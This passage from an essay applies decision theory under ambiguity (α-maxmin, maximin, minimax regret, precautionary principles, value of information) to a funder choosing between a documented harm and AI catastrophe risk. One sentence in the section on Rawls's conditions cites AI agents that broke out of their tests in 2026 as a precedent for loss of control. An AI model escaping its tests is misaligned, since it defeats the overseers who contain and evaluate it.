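Many people choose black in the first case and "red or yellow" in the second. Both bets have a known chance of winning, 40 in 120 and 80 in 120. But someone who maximised her expected winnings could not strictly prefer both bets, because no single set of probabilities fits both choices. She would prefer black to red only if she thought black more probable, and "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" only if she thought red more probable than black, since yellow wins either way.

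### The α-maxmin rule

Economists have proposed several rules that allow both choices. One of the best known, α-maxmin, uses a set of probabilities instead of a single one. The player works out the expected value of a bet under each probability she considers possible, then combines the lowest and the highest:

value = α × lowest expected value + (1 − α) × highest expected value

The number α measures her attitude to ambiguity. She is neutral at 0.5 and averse above 0.5. At 1 she considers only the lowest expected value. Even then, she is less cautious than she would be under maximin, where she would consider only the worst outcome, however improbable.

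In Ellsberg's urn, the chance of red is between 0 and 2/3, so a bet on red has an expected value between $0 and $6.67. Under the rule, the bet is worth 6.67 × (1 − α) dollars. If α is above 0.5, this is less than the $3.33 that a bet on black is worth, and a bet on "red or yellow" is worth more than one on "black or yellow".

Programme B saves 10 lives in expectation if *p* is 0.1 per cent and 500 if it is 5 per cent, so the rule gives it a value of:

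10α + 500 × (1 − α) = 500 − 490α

Ambiguity aversion favours Programme A, which always saves 100 lives, only when the aversion is strong, with α above about 0.82. A funder with an α of 0.7 is clearly averse to ambiguity, but she values Programme B at 157 lives and so still chooses it.

How averse to ambiguity the funder must be to prefer Programme A depends on the ends of her range for *p*. If the range also included 20 per cent, the figure that the worried group gave in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise, she would need an α above 0.95. If she excluded everything above 2 per cent, an α of 0.53 would be enough. This is a weakness of the rule, because adding one extreme forecaster to the panel can reverse the decision even if nobody else changes their mind.

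### Disliking risk and disliking ambiguity

People often defend programmes like A by saying that programmes like B are too risky. But a dislike of risk and a dislike of ambiguity can favour opposite programmes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak shows with a simplified world. A very bad event, such as a nuclear war, has a value of −100, a very good event has a value of 100, and the ordinary future has a value of 0. She compares three programmes:

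- A steady programme makes the ordinary future slightly more than 1 unit better.
- Existential insurance lowers the probability of the bad event by one percentage point.
- An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by one percentage point.

Each adds 1 unit of expected value, so someone who maximises expected value has no reason to prefer any of them.

A risk-avoidant person gives extra weight to the worse outcomes even when she knows every probability. In Buchak's theory, she starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight smaller than its probability. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability, and the bad and good events each have a probability of 10 per cent. There is then a 90 per cent chance of at least the ordinary future and a 10 per cent chance of the good event, so without any programme the world is worth:

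−100 + 0.9² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = −18

Insurance raises the 90 per cent to 91, which improves the total by 1.81. The lottery ticket raises the 10 per cent to 11, which improves the total by only 0.21. The steady programme improves the total by 1.

Ambiguity changes this ranking. Suppose insurance and the lottery ticket might each shift the probability by zero to two percentage points. The table shows what each programme adds for people with different attitudes.

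| Attitude | Steady programme | Insurance | Lottery ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral towards both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Risk-avoidant only | 1 | 1.81 | 0.21 |
| Ambiguity-averse only (α = 0.75) | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Risk-avoidant, α = 0.6 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.18 |
| Risk-avoidant, α = 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.11 |

Someone averse to both risk and ambiguity may prefer either the steady programme or insurance, depending on which aversion is stronger. Only ambiguity aversion can make the steady programme the best of the three options. Buchak finds it surprising that attitudes to risk alone never do this. People who avoid risk prefer insurance, and people who seek it prefer the lottery ticket.

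Programme B is insurance, so a funder who dislikes bad outcomes for the world has a reason to choose it, even though it will almost certainly save nobody. But Buchak's ranking assumes that the programmes have equal expected value and that the bad event is far worse than an ordinary future in which many people are poor or die young. Someone who objects to adding up losses across people might not accept the second assumption.

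### Dividing the money

A funder facing ambiguity might want to give something to each cause. Buchak shows that ambiguity aversion supports this only when the probabilities are linked so that if one is low, another has to be high.

Suppose two charities rely on opposing scientific theories, exactly one of which is right. Every $100 does 2 units of good if the charity's theory is right and 1 unit if it is wrong. The probability that the first theory is right lies between 25 and 75 per cent. A donor with an α of 0.75 who gives $200 to one charity can expect between 2.5 and 3.5 units of good, which she values at 2.75. If she gives $100 to each, she gets exactly 3 units whichever theory is right, so she should split the money. But if the two probabilities were unrelated, both could be as low as 25 per cent. Splitting would then give her the same range of 2.5 to 3.5, so it would have no advantage.

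Programmes A and B do not offset each other in this way. If half the money buys half the effect, the α-maxmin rule values an even split at the average of the two programmes' values, so funding one of them alone is always at least as good as splitting the money. Ambiguity aversion is a better reason to divide the budget for preventing catastrophe, for example between a project that helps only if AI progress is rapid and one that helps only if it is slow.

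Buchak adds that splitting may be a mistake when one programme protects against an ambiguous danger that already exists. An ambiguity-averse donor might then want to give everything to that programme. Whether this applies to Programme B depends on what the funder wants to make less ambiguous.

### One's own effect and the state of the world

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity aversion. A person may dislike ambiguity in the difference she makes, meaning how much better the world is than if she had done nothing, or she may dislike ambiguity in how good the world is overall. The value of 500 − 490α for Programme B measures the difference the funder makes.

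If she judges by the state of the world, she has to count everyone expected to die, including those she cannot save. Suppose the documented harm kills 100 people unless she funds Programme A.

| Expected deaths | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| With Programme A | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| With Programme B | 10,090 | 499,600 |

The worst case for the world is now a *p* of 5 per cent, which is exactly where Programme B does the most good. The weight α therefore falls on the 500 lives it saves there, and its value is:

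500α + 10 × (1 − α) = 10 + 490α

Programme B is better when α is above about 0.18. The more the funder dislikes ambiguity, the more she should favour it.

| α | Value of B, judged by difference made | Value of B, judged by state of the world | Value of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 451 | 59 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 255 | 255 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 157 | 353 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 59 | 451 | 100 |

A funder with an α of 0.9 would choose Programme A if she judged the programmes by what her own contribution achieves, and Programme B if she judged them by how the world turns out, even though her attitude to ambiguity is the same in both cases. If she chooses A, she can say exactly what her money achieved, but everyone still faces the same unknown probability of catastrophe.

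### When the remedy is also ambiguous

The example makes this reversal look more certain than it is, because it treats *p* as ambiguous but assumes that Programme B removes exactly a thousandth of it. Greaves and colleagues claim only that there is no particular reason to think work against extinction makes the world's prospects more ambiguous. In Buchak's example, by contrast, the danger is known and the remedy is ambiguous, which is why ambiguity aversion counts against insurance there.

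A real funder would be unsure about both. A funder who judges by the state of the world and has an α of 1 considers only the worst case. At a *p* of 5 per cent, the expected death toll is 500,000, and Programme B must remove at least one part in 5,000 of that risk, a fifth of its assumed effect, to save as many people as Programme A. If she is sure B would achieve at least that, she should choose it. She should choose A if B might do nothing, because in her worst case the catastrophe is likely and B has no effect on it.

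So a strongly ambiguity-averse person who cares about the world needs firm evidence about the remedy, but not a firm estimate of the threat. Tests of whether hackers can steal a model's weights could provide part of that evidence.

Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* found a similar pattern when it modelled donations to several causes. It compared two projects to reduce existential risk. The riskier one had the higher expected value, but it was less likely to have any effect, and it was less clear whether that effect would be good or bad. The conservative one was more likely to help and less likely to backfire. The paper scored each project by its benefit per $1,000, assuming the benefits last between 100 and 1,000 years.

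| | No aversion to risk or ambiguity | Higher ambiguity aversion about the difference made |
|---|---|---|
| Riskier project | At least 1,000 | Worse than doing nothing |
| Conservative project | At least 100 | At least 100 |
| Malaria charity | At least 10 | At least 10 |

When the same ambiguity aversion was added to a version of the model that focused on avoiding the worst states of the world, the riskier project also became worse than doing nothing. The conservative project stayed positive, but its score fell to the malaria charity's level. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that many of the inputs were guesses, so the scores are not good estimates of what any project is worth. The model is more useful for showing that ambiguity aversion can rule out one project against catastrophe while barely affecting another, which means a funder cannot use ambiguity aversion to dismiss the whole cause.

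### Whether benevolence is about making a difference

Ambiguity aversion supports Programme A most clearly when the funder looks at her own contribution, so it matters whether she should look at it that way. Greaves and colleagues argue that a purely benevolent person wants the world to be better, whether or not she is the one who improves it. They support this with a case in which two people who dislike ambiguity in their own effects together make things worse.

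In their case, two donors each bet on one of two urns. One urn has 50 black and 50 red balls, and the other has 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. Someone draws one ball from each urn. The first donor wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and the second wins if the ball from hers is red. Suppose a win on the known urn saves 10 lives and a win on the unknown urn saves 11. Each donor thinks her chance of winning on the unknown urn is between 40 and 60 per cent, and each has an α of 0.8. The unknown urn is then worth:

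11 × (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 4.84 lives

The known urn is worth 5 lives, so both donors choose it. Exactly one of them wins, and 10 people live. If both had chosen the unknown urn, exactly one would still have won, but 11 people would have lived. The donors knew this in advance, but concern for their own records led them to choices that were certain to save one fewer person.

The case is a convincing objection to ambiguity aversion in general, but it does not show that choosing Programme A has a similar disadvantage. The donors' ambiguities cancel because one donor wins whenever the other loses. But if 500 funders chose Programme B, their results would all depend on the same *p*, so nobody could be sure that these funders had done better than 500 who chose Programme A.

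Greaves and colleagues have a further objection, which is to risk aversion, rather than ambiguity aversion, about the difference one makes. Suppose a fair coin will leave the world with 10 units of good if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. One action adds 10 units either way, so the world ends up with 20 or 10. Another adds nothing on heads and 21 on tails, so the world ends up with 10 or 21. Both actions give an even chance of 10, but the second is better for the world because its other outcome is 21 instead of 20. A person who wants to be sure of making a difference may still choose the first. This objection does not apply to ambiguity aversion, because an α-maxmin donor who looks at the difference she makes will still prefer an action that is better in this way under every probability she considers possible.

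### Meaning, accountability and the starting point

One reply is that people reasonably want their lives to mean something. A donor who pays for mosquito nets can expect to save some children's lives. If she gives the same money to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen, her sacrifice may seem to have achieved nothing. Greaves and colleagues think this explains many people's preferences but doubt it justifies them. In their view, someone who seeks meaning through benevolence would do better to be benevolent than to settle for a "semi-egoistic halfway house".

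Another reply appeals to accountability. People commonly hold a person more responsible for what she causes than for what would have happened anyway. A funder also has to tell a board or taxpayers what their money did, and she can judge the effects of one programme more easily than the prospects of the whole world. These are good reasons to keep records and to avoid projects that might backfire. They are weaker reasons to choose Programme A, especially for a public agency, because its citizens presumably care more about how many of them die than about how many lives it can claim to have saved. Buchak leaves open whether donors should follow their own attitude to ambiguity or that of the people they are trying to help, and whether they should think of giving as their own project or a shared one.

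Judging by the difference one makes also requires a starting point, and the choice of starting point can decide the result. Imagine a funder with an α of 0.9 who already pays for Programme B and is wondering whether to switch to Programme A. Compared with carrying on, switching saves 90 more lives if *p* is 0.1 per cent and 400 fewer if it is 5 per cent. The rule values the switch at:

0.9 × (−400) + 0.1 × 90 = −351

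She should therefore keep Programme B. If she had started with no programme, or with Programme A, the same rule and the same α would have led her to fund Programme A. Because her preference depends on last year's budget, it is a poor reason to think that one problem has a stronger claim to funding than the other.

Near-term programmes may also be more ambiguous than they look. Greaves and colleagues mention in a footnote that the distant effects of such programmes are very ambiguous, perhaps more so than those of work against existential risk. People whose lives Programme A saves will have children, take jobs and vote, and nobody knows how all this will affect others. Suppose those later effects could be anything from 500 lives lost to 500 lives saved. A funder with an α of 0.9 who measures her own difference would value Programme A at:

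100 + 0.9 × (−500) + 0.1 × 500 = −300

The funder would rather do nothing. Programme B would also have uncertain side effects, so this calculation is not an argument for choosing it. She could avoid paralysis by counting only the effects she can foresee, but her decision would then depend largely on a rule about which effects to count.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is rational

Some economists think ambiguity aversion is a mistake, whatever the ambiguity is about. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that anyone who accepts Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as turning down information.

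Ellsberg's three-colour urn shows how this can happen. Suppose the player has to bet on red or black and also wins if the ball is yellow. With no further information she bets on red, because "red or yellow" has a known chance of two in three. Now someone offers to tell her, free and before she bets, whether the ball is yellow.

1. If the ball is yellow, she has already won.
2. If it isn't, she updates each probability in her set. The chance of black is now between one in three and certainty, while the chance of red is between zero and two in three.
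3. She therefore bets on black.
4. But betting on black whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on "black or yellow", which she thought worse than "red or yellow" at the start.

Her preferences are dynamically inconsistent, meaning she makes a plan and then wants to abandon it when she learns something she knew she might learn. If she foresees this, she will refuse the free information so that she can keep to her first choice. A funder with such preferences might also turn down free evidence, which would be awkward for anyone who favours Programme A because its evidence is better.

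An ambiguity-averse person could instead commit to her original plan. Al-Najjar and Weinstein give an example in which this leads to a different absurdity. To stay consistent, she has to let a later choice depend on money she has already spent, even though spending it changed neither her information nor what she could gain from that choice.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people make Ellsberg's choices because they misapply a sensible habit. In ordinary life, someone who offers a bet with unknown odds may have rigged them, so it makes sense to be wary. In an experiment nobody can change the odds, but people remain wary. A funder may be right to be wary of figures from applicants who want her money. But that is a reason to distrust the applicants, and it would disappear if someone with no stake in the decision had produced the same range.

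Defenders of ambiguity aversion reply that people may still find it appealing after careful thought. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with critics that existing theories fail to show that Ellsberg's choices are rational, but he thinks a rational person facing ambiguity should aim for robustness instead of trying to avoid ambiguity. Robust choices depend on the context, so on his view they can legitimately break the usual rules of consistency. If he is right, the inconsistency in the urn example does not by itself prove that the player is irrational.

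The alternative to ambiguity aversion is to settle on one probability and maximise expected value. This avoids the inconsistencies, but it does not determine which probability to use. Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede in their *Rejoinder* (2009) that the standard approach does not explain what makes beliefs reasonable. A funder who settled on a *p* of 0.5 per cent and one who settled on 2 per cent would both be consistent, but they would choose different programmes.

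## Maximin, minimax regret and the precautionary principle

Even a very ambiguity-averse funder needs a range for *p*. Some decision rules use no probabilities, so people could apply them even if they thought nobody knew anything about *p*. The two best known are maximin and minimax regret.

A person who follows maximin chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A person who follows minimax regret first works out each option's regret, which is how far it would fall short of the best available option, in every state of the world she considers possible. She then chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

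### Opposite verdicts on the two programmes

Three states of the world matter to the funder: no catastrophe is coming, one is coming that Programme B would prevent, or one is coming that Programme B would not prevent. Suppose the documented harm will kill 100 people unless she funds Programme A, and a catastrophe would kill 10 million other people.

| | No catastrophe coming | Coming, B would prevent it | Coming, B would not prevent it | Worst case |
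|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths with A | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Deaths with B | 100 | 100 | 10,000,100 | 10,000,100 |
| Regret of A | 0 | 9,999,900 | 0 | 9,999,900 |
| Regret of B | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Under maximin she should choose Programme A, because the worst outcome with Programme B is a catastrophe plus 100 more deaths. Programme B only makes a catastrophe less likely, and maximin does not depend on probabilities. Even if Programme B removed 99 per cent of *p*, its worst outcome would still be 10,000,100 deaths. This may be surprising, since people often think of maximin as a rule for avoiding catastrophes.

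Under minimax regret, she should choose Programme B. If it turns out to be unnecessary or ineffective, she loses 100 lives. If she funds Programme A when Programme B would have prevented a catastrophe, she loses almost 10 million.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson found the same conflict in a case about a dying lake, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might be useless. The iron acetate will certainly do some harm to land animals that drink the water. Hansson values the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Minimax regret favors treating the lake, because leaving it alone could turn out 7 worse than treating it, while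 treating it could turn out at most 5 worse than leaving it alone.

Hansson considers leaving the lake alone the precautionary choice, since treatment could cause the worst result. Chisholm and Clarke, who defend minimax regret, think precaution includes measures that may not work, as long as the damage they might prevent is large enough. Their view makes Programme B the cautious choice, whereas Hansson's makes it Programme A.

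### Options that remove the worst case

Maximin favours guarding against a catastrophe only if some option rules the catastrophe out. Suppose a government could ban advanced AI, and the ban was certain to work but would cause 100,000 deaths by delaying medical discoveries. The worst outcome is 10 million deaths without the ban and 100,000 with it, so under maximin the government should impose the ban, however small *p* is.

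A real ban might fail. If a secret laboratory built the dangerous system anyway, the catastrophe would come on top of the 100,000 deaths from delay, for a total of 10.1 million deaths. Once the government accepts that this could happen, maximin counts against the ban. Countries might also go to war to enforce a ban, or a pandemic might kill millions of people whom more advanced AI could have helped to save. Anyone who uses maximin to support a ban therefore has to dismiss these outcomes as unrealistic while still counting AI catastrophe as a possible outcome.

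### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

The political philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it was reasonable only in special circumstances. He gave three conditions:

- The person choosing has no reliable probabilities.
- She cares little about anything she could gain beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options she would reject have outcomes that she could hardly accept.

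The philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a precautionary principle in 2006, adding that the threat must be realistic. He illustrates it with two gambles. In one you either win $100 or get shot, and in the other you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, it would be foolhardy to risk being shot for an extra $50.

AI catastrophe comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities, since the estimates of well-informed people differ by a factor of a hundred. But a funder who is confident that *p* is between 0.1 and 5 per cent isn't completely ignorant. She believes the chance of no catastrophe is at least 95 per cent, and she would have to ignore this to follow maximin.

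The deaths of 10 million people are an outcome one could hardly accept. But the guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Programme B doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, because a catastrophe could still happen. A successful ban would guarantee something like today's world, which many people would accept, though perhaps not someone dying of a disease that AI might help cure.

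Whether the threat is realistic depends on the standard used. The philosopher David Resnik argues that a threat can be plausible even if it is extremely improbable, and he would judge plausibility by considerations such as precedent, analogy and coherence. The agents that broke out of their tests in 2026 are a precedent for the early steps of a loss of control, but not for the final step. Calling the threat realistic still seems reasonable, because people can describe how it could happen and many of those who build AI take it seriously.

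The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. The possible gains from AI are harder to dismiss. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2024) gives slowing AI research as an example of deep uncertainty, since it might help prevent human extinction or might delay great improvements in millions of lives.

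How much people would have to give up depends on the precautionary measure. Few people would object if companies spent a little more on protecting their model weights, but a ban could mean giving up new medicines. The funder can't say that she cares little about the 100 lives that Programme A would save. If she says instead that 100 lives count for little beside 10 million, she is comparing the sizes of two losses, and then she has every reason to ask how likely each one is.

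The economist Jonathan Aldred reads the condition differently. He thinks some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. On this reading, the benefits of AI would not matter, however large. But societies accept small risks of disaster in return for ordinary benefits, as Nordhaus argued against Weitzman, and it's hard to see how they could avoid doing so.

### Sunstein's four objections

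Sunstein examines four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown. The weakest, in his view, is that the argument for maximin is trivial. If people could avoid a possible catastrophe by paying a dollar, they should obviously pay, and they would not need a special rule to decide that. Sunstein agrees that real disputes are rarely like this. Precautions usually cost money and create risks, so a defender of maximin has to explain why people should follow it even when they care a lot about what they would lose.

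Economists also objected to Rawls that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin, since anyone else would accept a slightly lower minimum for a large enough gain. Sunstein thinks this misses the point because people under Knightian uncertainty don't know how likely the worst outcome is. It would be absurd to refuse a 99.9999 per cent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of something terrible, but they don't know that the chance is tiny. He concedes that the objection has force when they know that the probability lies within a range that is low throughout. It therefore has some force against a funder whose range ends at 5 per cent.

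The economist Milton Friedman and others denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, because people act as if they assigned a probability to every event. For example, a funder who maximises expected value and chooses Programme A is acting as if *p* were below 1 per cent. Sunstein replies that one could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors react to cars and strangers, but this doesn't mean the dogs never face real uncertainty. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm in the next 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 per cent, and sees no basis for an answer.

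The objection he takes most seriously is that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare, because regulators can usually give at least a rough range. He accepts this but replies that some exceptions exist today.

Sunstein concludes that the case for maximin depends on how much worse one option's worst outcome is than the other's, and on what people would lose by avoiding the worse outcome. People can often estimate both roughly without knowing the probabilities. Maximin makes most sense when the worst outcomes differ greatly, the possible gains are similar, and following the rule does not cause very large losses. He also thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he gives AI as one example.

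By this test, the maximin argument for Programme A is very weak. The worst outcomes of the two programmes are 10,000,000 and 10,000,100 deaths, a difference of 0.001 per cent. A ban that was sure to work would improve the worst outcome much more, but a government would also have to consider how much society would give up.

Sunstein also worries that a society could face too many possible catastrophes. Suppose it faces 1,000 hazards that might be catastrophic but whose probabilities are unknown, and another 1,000 that are bad or extremely bad but never catastrophic, with known probabilities of between 1 and 90 per cent. Removing any hazard is expensive. If the society starts with the possible catastrophes, it may run out of money after removing one and have nothing left for harms that are 90 per cent likely.

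Someone who wants money to prevent AI catastrophe therefore needs to explain why it deserves priority over every other unquantified threat. Maximin may not help, because if each of several hazards could kill everyone, removing one would leave the worst outcome unchanged. Still, the example counts against unlimited spending on worst cases, not against a single Programme B that costs no more than Programme A.

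### Why Manski prefers minimax regret

The statistician Leonard Savage complained in 1951 that maximin was too pessimistic, as Dominitz and Manski recount in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). He proposed the rule that became known as minimax regret. Manski favours it partly because it accounts for both possible errors and how large a loss each would cause.

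He contrasts it with the usual way of testing a new medical treatment. Researchers typically allow a 5 per cent chance of adopting a treatment that is no better than the old one, but a 10 to 20 per cent chance of rejecting one that is better. They use these limits regardless of how much patients would lose from either mistake. A person who won't act against AI catastrophe until the evidence is firm similarly guards more strictly against a false alarm than against a missed danger. Under minimax regret, she would have to compare the losses from the two mistakes.

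Manski also likes the rule because it can recommend dividing resources. Suppose that half the money buys half the effect. Programme A saves 100 lives and Programme B saves between 10 and 500 in expectation, depending on *p*. If the funder gives everything to Programme A, her regret could be as high as 400 lives. If she gives everything to Programme B, it could be as high as 90. Now suppose she gives a fraction *f* of the money to Programme B. Her regret is 400 × (1 − *f*) if *p* is 5 per cent and 90 × *f* if *p* is 0.1 per cent. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal:

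*f* = 400/(400 + 90) ≈ 0.82

She should therefore give 82 per cent of the money to Programme B and 18 per cent to Programme A, which limits her regret to about 73 lives. Ambiguity aversion gave her no such reason to split the money. Minimax regret also gives the same answer whether she counts lives saved or total deaths. She compares the programmes in the same state of the world, so the deaths that neither would prevent cancel out.

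A serious objection to minimax regret is that a single far-fetched state can decide the result. Suppose the funder realises that safety research might cause a catastrophe by giving a company false confidence in a dangerous system. She adds a state in which nobody dies if she funds Programme A, but 10,000,100 people die if she funds Programme B. The largest regret for Programme B is now 10,000,100, slightly more than the 9,999,900 for Programme A. If she has to choose one programme, she must now choose A under this rule, however unlikely the new state is. The rule also favours paying the stranger who claims to have magic powers, unless she declares his threat impossible, because refusing has an enormous possible regret.

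Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, try to make such rules less rigid. They object to treating every state as either fully possible or impossible, so they give each state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1 and multiply the regret in that state by it. These degrees don't have to add up to 1, so they are not probabilities. If the funder gave 0.1 to the state in which Programme B backfires and 1 to the others, Programme B's largest weighted regret would be about 1 million, and she would choose it again.

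The same weighting can make maximin give absurd results. If all welfare values are positive, a state considered impossible has a membership of zero, and so a weighted welfare of zero, which makes it the worst case for every option.

Weighted regret is an improvement, but the funder still has to decide how seriously to take one state compared with another, which is close to the judgment she hoped to avoid by not using probabilities. Dominitz and Manski themselves say it remains to be seen how useful decision makers will find the idea.

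### The forms of the precautionary principle

Official documents that call for caution usually invoke the precautionary principle, which is really a family of principles. Most versions have three parts. They specify a kind of damage, a standard of evidence that the threat must meet, and a remedy that people should apply if it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses many versions, including these:

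| Version | Damage | Knowledge | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible | Less than full scientific certainty | Don't use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement, 1998 | Harm to health or the environment | Cause and effect not fully established | Take precautions, with the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead |
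| Gardiner, 2006 | Unacceptable | Realistic threat, no reliable probabilities | Follow maximin if little is lost by doing so |
| Peterson, 2003 | Worse than a fixed limit | Any probability above zero | Strike the option off the list |

The Rio Declaration, from a United Nations conference on the environment, contains a weak form of the principle. If governments applied it to AI, they could not use incomplete evidence alone as an excuse for doing nothing about the threat of catastrophe. But the principle covers only cost-effective measures, so they would still have to compare Programme B with other uses of the money.

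The Wingspread statement, drawn up by around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, is stronger because it calls for action. The usual idea is that an activity's supporters should show that it is safe enough, not that it is completely safe, which critics have complained nobody can prove. An AI company would then have to meet some safety standard before releasing a new system, which would give it a reason to look for dangers instead of avoiding finding out about them. This requirement would not help the funder, because neither of her programmes is the dangerous activity.

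The philosopher Martin Peterson's 2003 version helps her even less, because it rules out every option that could lead to a sufficiently bad outcome. A catastrophe could happen whichever programme she funds, so it would rule out both.

The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to avoid such results by requiring that the remedy be proportionate to the threat. One part of this requirement is consistency, which means that the principle must not forbid the remedy it recommends. Suppose a government bans advanced AI because it accepts the mere possibility of a catastrophe as sufficient evidence. If the ban might cause a war that kills millions, the same principle forbids the ban. The government could demand stronger evidence of both dangers, but then it would need to show that the evidence about AI meets the higher standard. The other part is efficiency, which means choosing the cheapest of the remedies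 that meet the consistency requirement.

Steel also gives a historical argument for precaution. He examined cases of ignored warnings and cases that critics had called excessive precaution. In the second group, he found that governments had often not regulated at all, and that most of the measures they did take were limited and fairly easy to reverse, such as an American warning label on products containing saccharin. This is good evidence that governments have erred more seriously through delay than through haste. But it supports limited, reversible precautions much better than it supports a ban on a technology with many uses.

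### The charge of incoherence

Peterson has also argued that the precautionary principle is incoherent, and Stewart explains and extends his results. One result concerns a version of the principle on which two options are equally good if they are equally likely to lead to catastrophe. This conflicts with the obvious idea that, other things being equal, it is better to make a bad outcome less likely, because one option might have better results whenever no catastrophe happens. A defender of precaution can answer by using other considerations to choose between equally dangerous options.

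Peterson's other result is harder to answer, because it concerns a much weaker principle. Suppose that two options could lead to equally terrible catastrophes, and that neither chance is negligible. The principle says that if one option is sufficiently more likely to lead to catastrophe, people should choose the other. Imagine two AI policies with these chances:

| | Catastrophe | Ordinary progress | Cures for most cancers |
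|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious policy | 1% | 98% | 1% |
| Bold policy | 1.1% | 8.9% | 90% |

If a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to count as "sufficiently more likely", the principle forbids the bold policy. Yet many people would think the policy's large benefit could justify a slightly higher risk. Peterson thinks advocates of precaution must allow some trade-off between an outcome's probability and its value, and that the principle rules this out.

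The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem replied that Peterson's proof assumes people can compare the value of every outcome, whereas the principle is meant for cases in which they can't. Steel objected that nobody can say exactly how much extra risk of catastrophe would cancel out a given benefit. Stewart shows that the conflict arises without either assumption, as long as the riskier option is acceptable in at least one pair like these. Nobody has to judge that option better or exactly as good, or rank any other outcomes.

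"Incoherence" is still a rather strong word for this. The result means people can't hold both that a sufficiently higher risk of catastrophe always settles the matter and that it sometimes doesn't. A defender could say that the acceptable amount of extra risk depends on the benefit, but the principle would then look more like ordinary weighing of risks and benefits. The principle also doesn't settle the choice when people can't tell which option is more dangerous, as may be the case with a ban that could either prevent a catastrophe or provoke a war.

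Stewart suggests using the two kinds of reasoning one after the other. On an approach he takes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, people would first keep every option that has the highest expected value under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then choose among those by a more cautious rule. The funder's range for *p* includes values on both sides of the break-even point, so both programmes pass the first stage. At the second stage she would still have to decide between maximin, which favours A, and minimax regret, which favours B.

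### Precaution against present harms

People on both sides can appeal to precaution, because many documented harms are uncertain in size or cause. Asbestos, a standard example in favour of the precautionary principle, was harming people before scientists had established its link to lung disease. By the time they did, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

Chatbots may be a similar case, because their part in a suicide or a delusion is hard to establish. A regulator who insisted on proof of causation might wait for years. Under the Wingspread statement, she could require companies to interrupt conversations about suicide and direct users to help, even though cause and effect are not fully established. If the chatbots turned out to be harmless, the requirement would have done little harm. Anyone who calls precaution about AI catastrophe unscientific would have to say the same about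 this requirement.

Some versions of the precautionary principle concern what to assume while evidence is missing. When toxicologists know how much of a chemical is acceptable for animals, they usually divide the amount by 100 to set a limit for people. This allows for what they don't know, and does not imply that people are 100 times as sensitive. Officials who use face recognition could similarly assume several unknown wrongful arrests for each known one. Critics object that such assumptions may distort people's beliefs, so officials should keep the cautious figure separate from their best estimate.

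The funder's decision also changes once she admits that the documented harm is uncertain. Suppose under-reporting may have hidden much of it, so Programme A would save between 100 and 600 lives. Programme B still saves between 10 and 500 in expectation. The largest regret from choosing A is 500 − 100 = 400 lives, and the largest from choosing B is 600 − 10 = 590. Under minimax regret she should now choose A or, if she can divide the money, give A about 60 per cent of it.

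## The value of waiting for more evidence

The funder has so far had to choose a programme immediately, but she could also keep the money for now and see whether the evidence about *p* improves. Weak evidence justifies waiting only if she can learn enough, soon enough, to make up for what she loses in the meantime.

### What perfect evidence would be worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to turn out if the person making it learns something first. Suppose the funder again gives even odds to a *p* of 0.1 per cent and a *p* of 5 per cent. If she decides now, she chooses Programme B, which saves 255 lives on average.

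Now imagine a perfectly reliable study that would tell her which value is right. If *p* is 0.1 per cent, she will fund Programme A and save 100 lives instead of 10. If it is 5 per cent, she will fund Programme B and save 500. Before she knows the result, she can expect to save:

½ × 100 + ½ × 500 = 300

The study is therefore worth 45 lives. All of the gain comes from the case in which *p* is low, because if *p* is high she would choose Programme B even without the study. If waiting for the study makes both programmes less effective by the same proportion, it is worthwhile only when that proportion is below 15 per cent, since 85 per cent of 300 is 255.

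A sceptic can gain from the study too, so doubting that a catastrophe is likely is not a reason to oppose research into how likely it is. Someone who puts the chance of the higher value at only 10 per cent would fund Programme A today and save 100 lives. With the study, she could expect to save 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 500 = 140 lives, or 40 more. She would still gain if the delay reduced the 140 by less than about 29 per cent.

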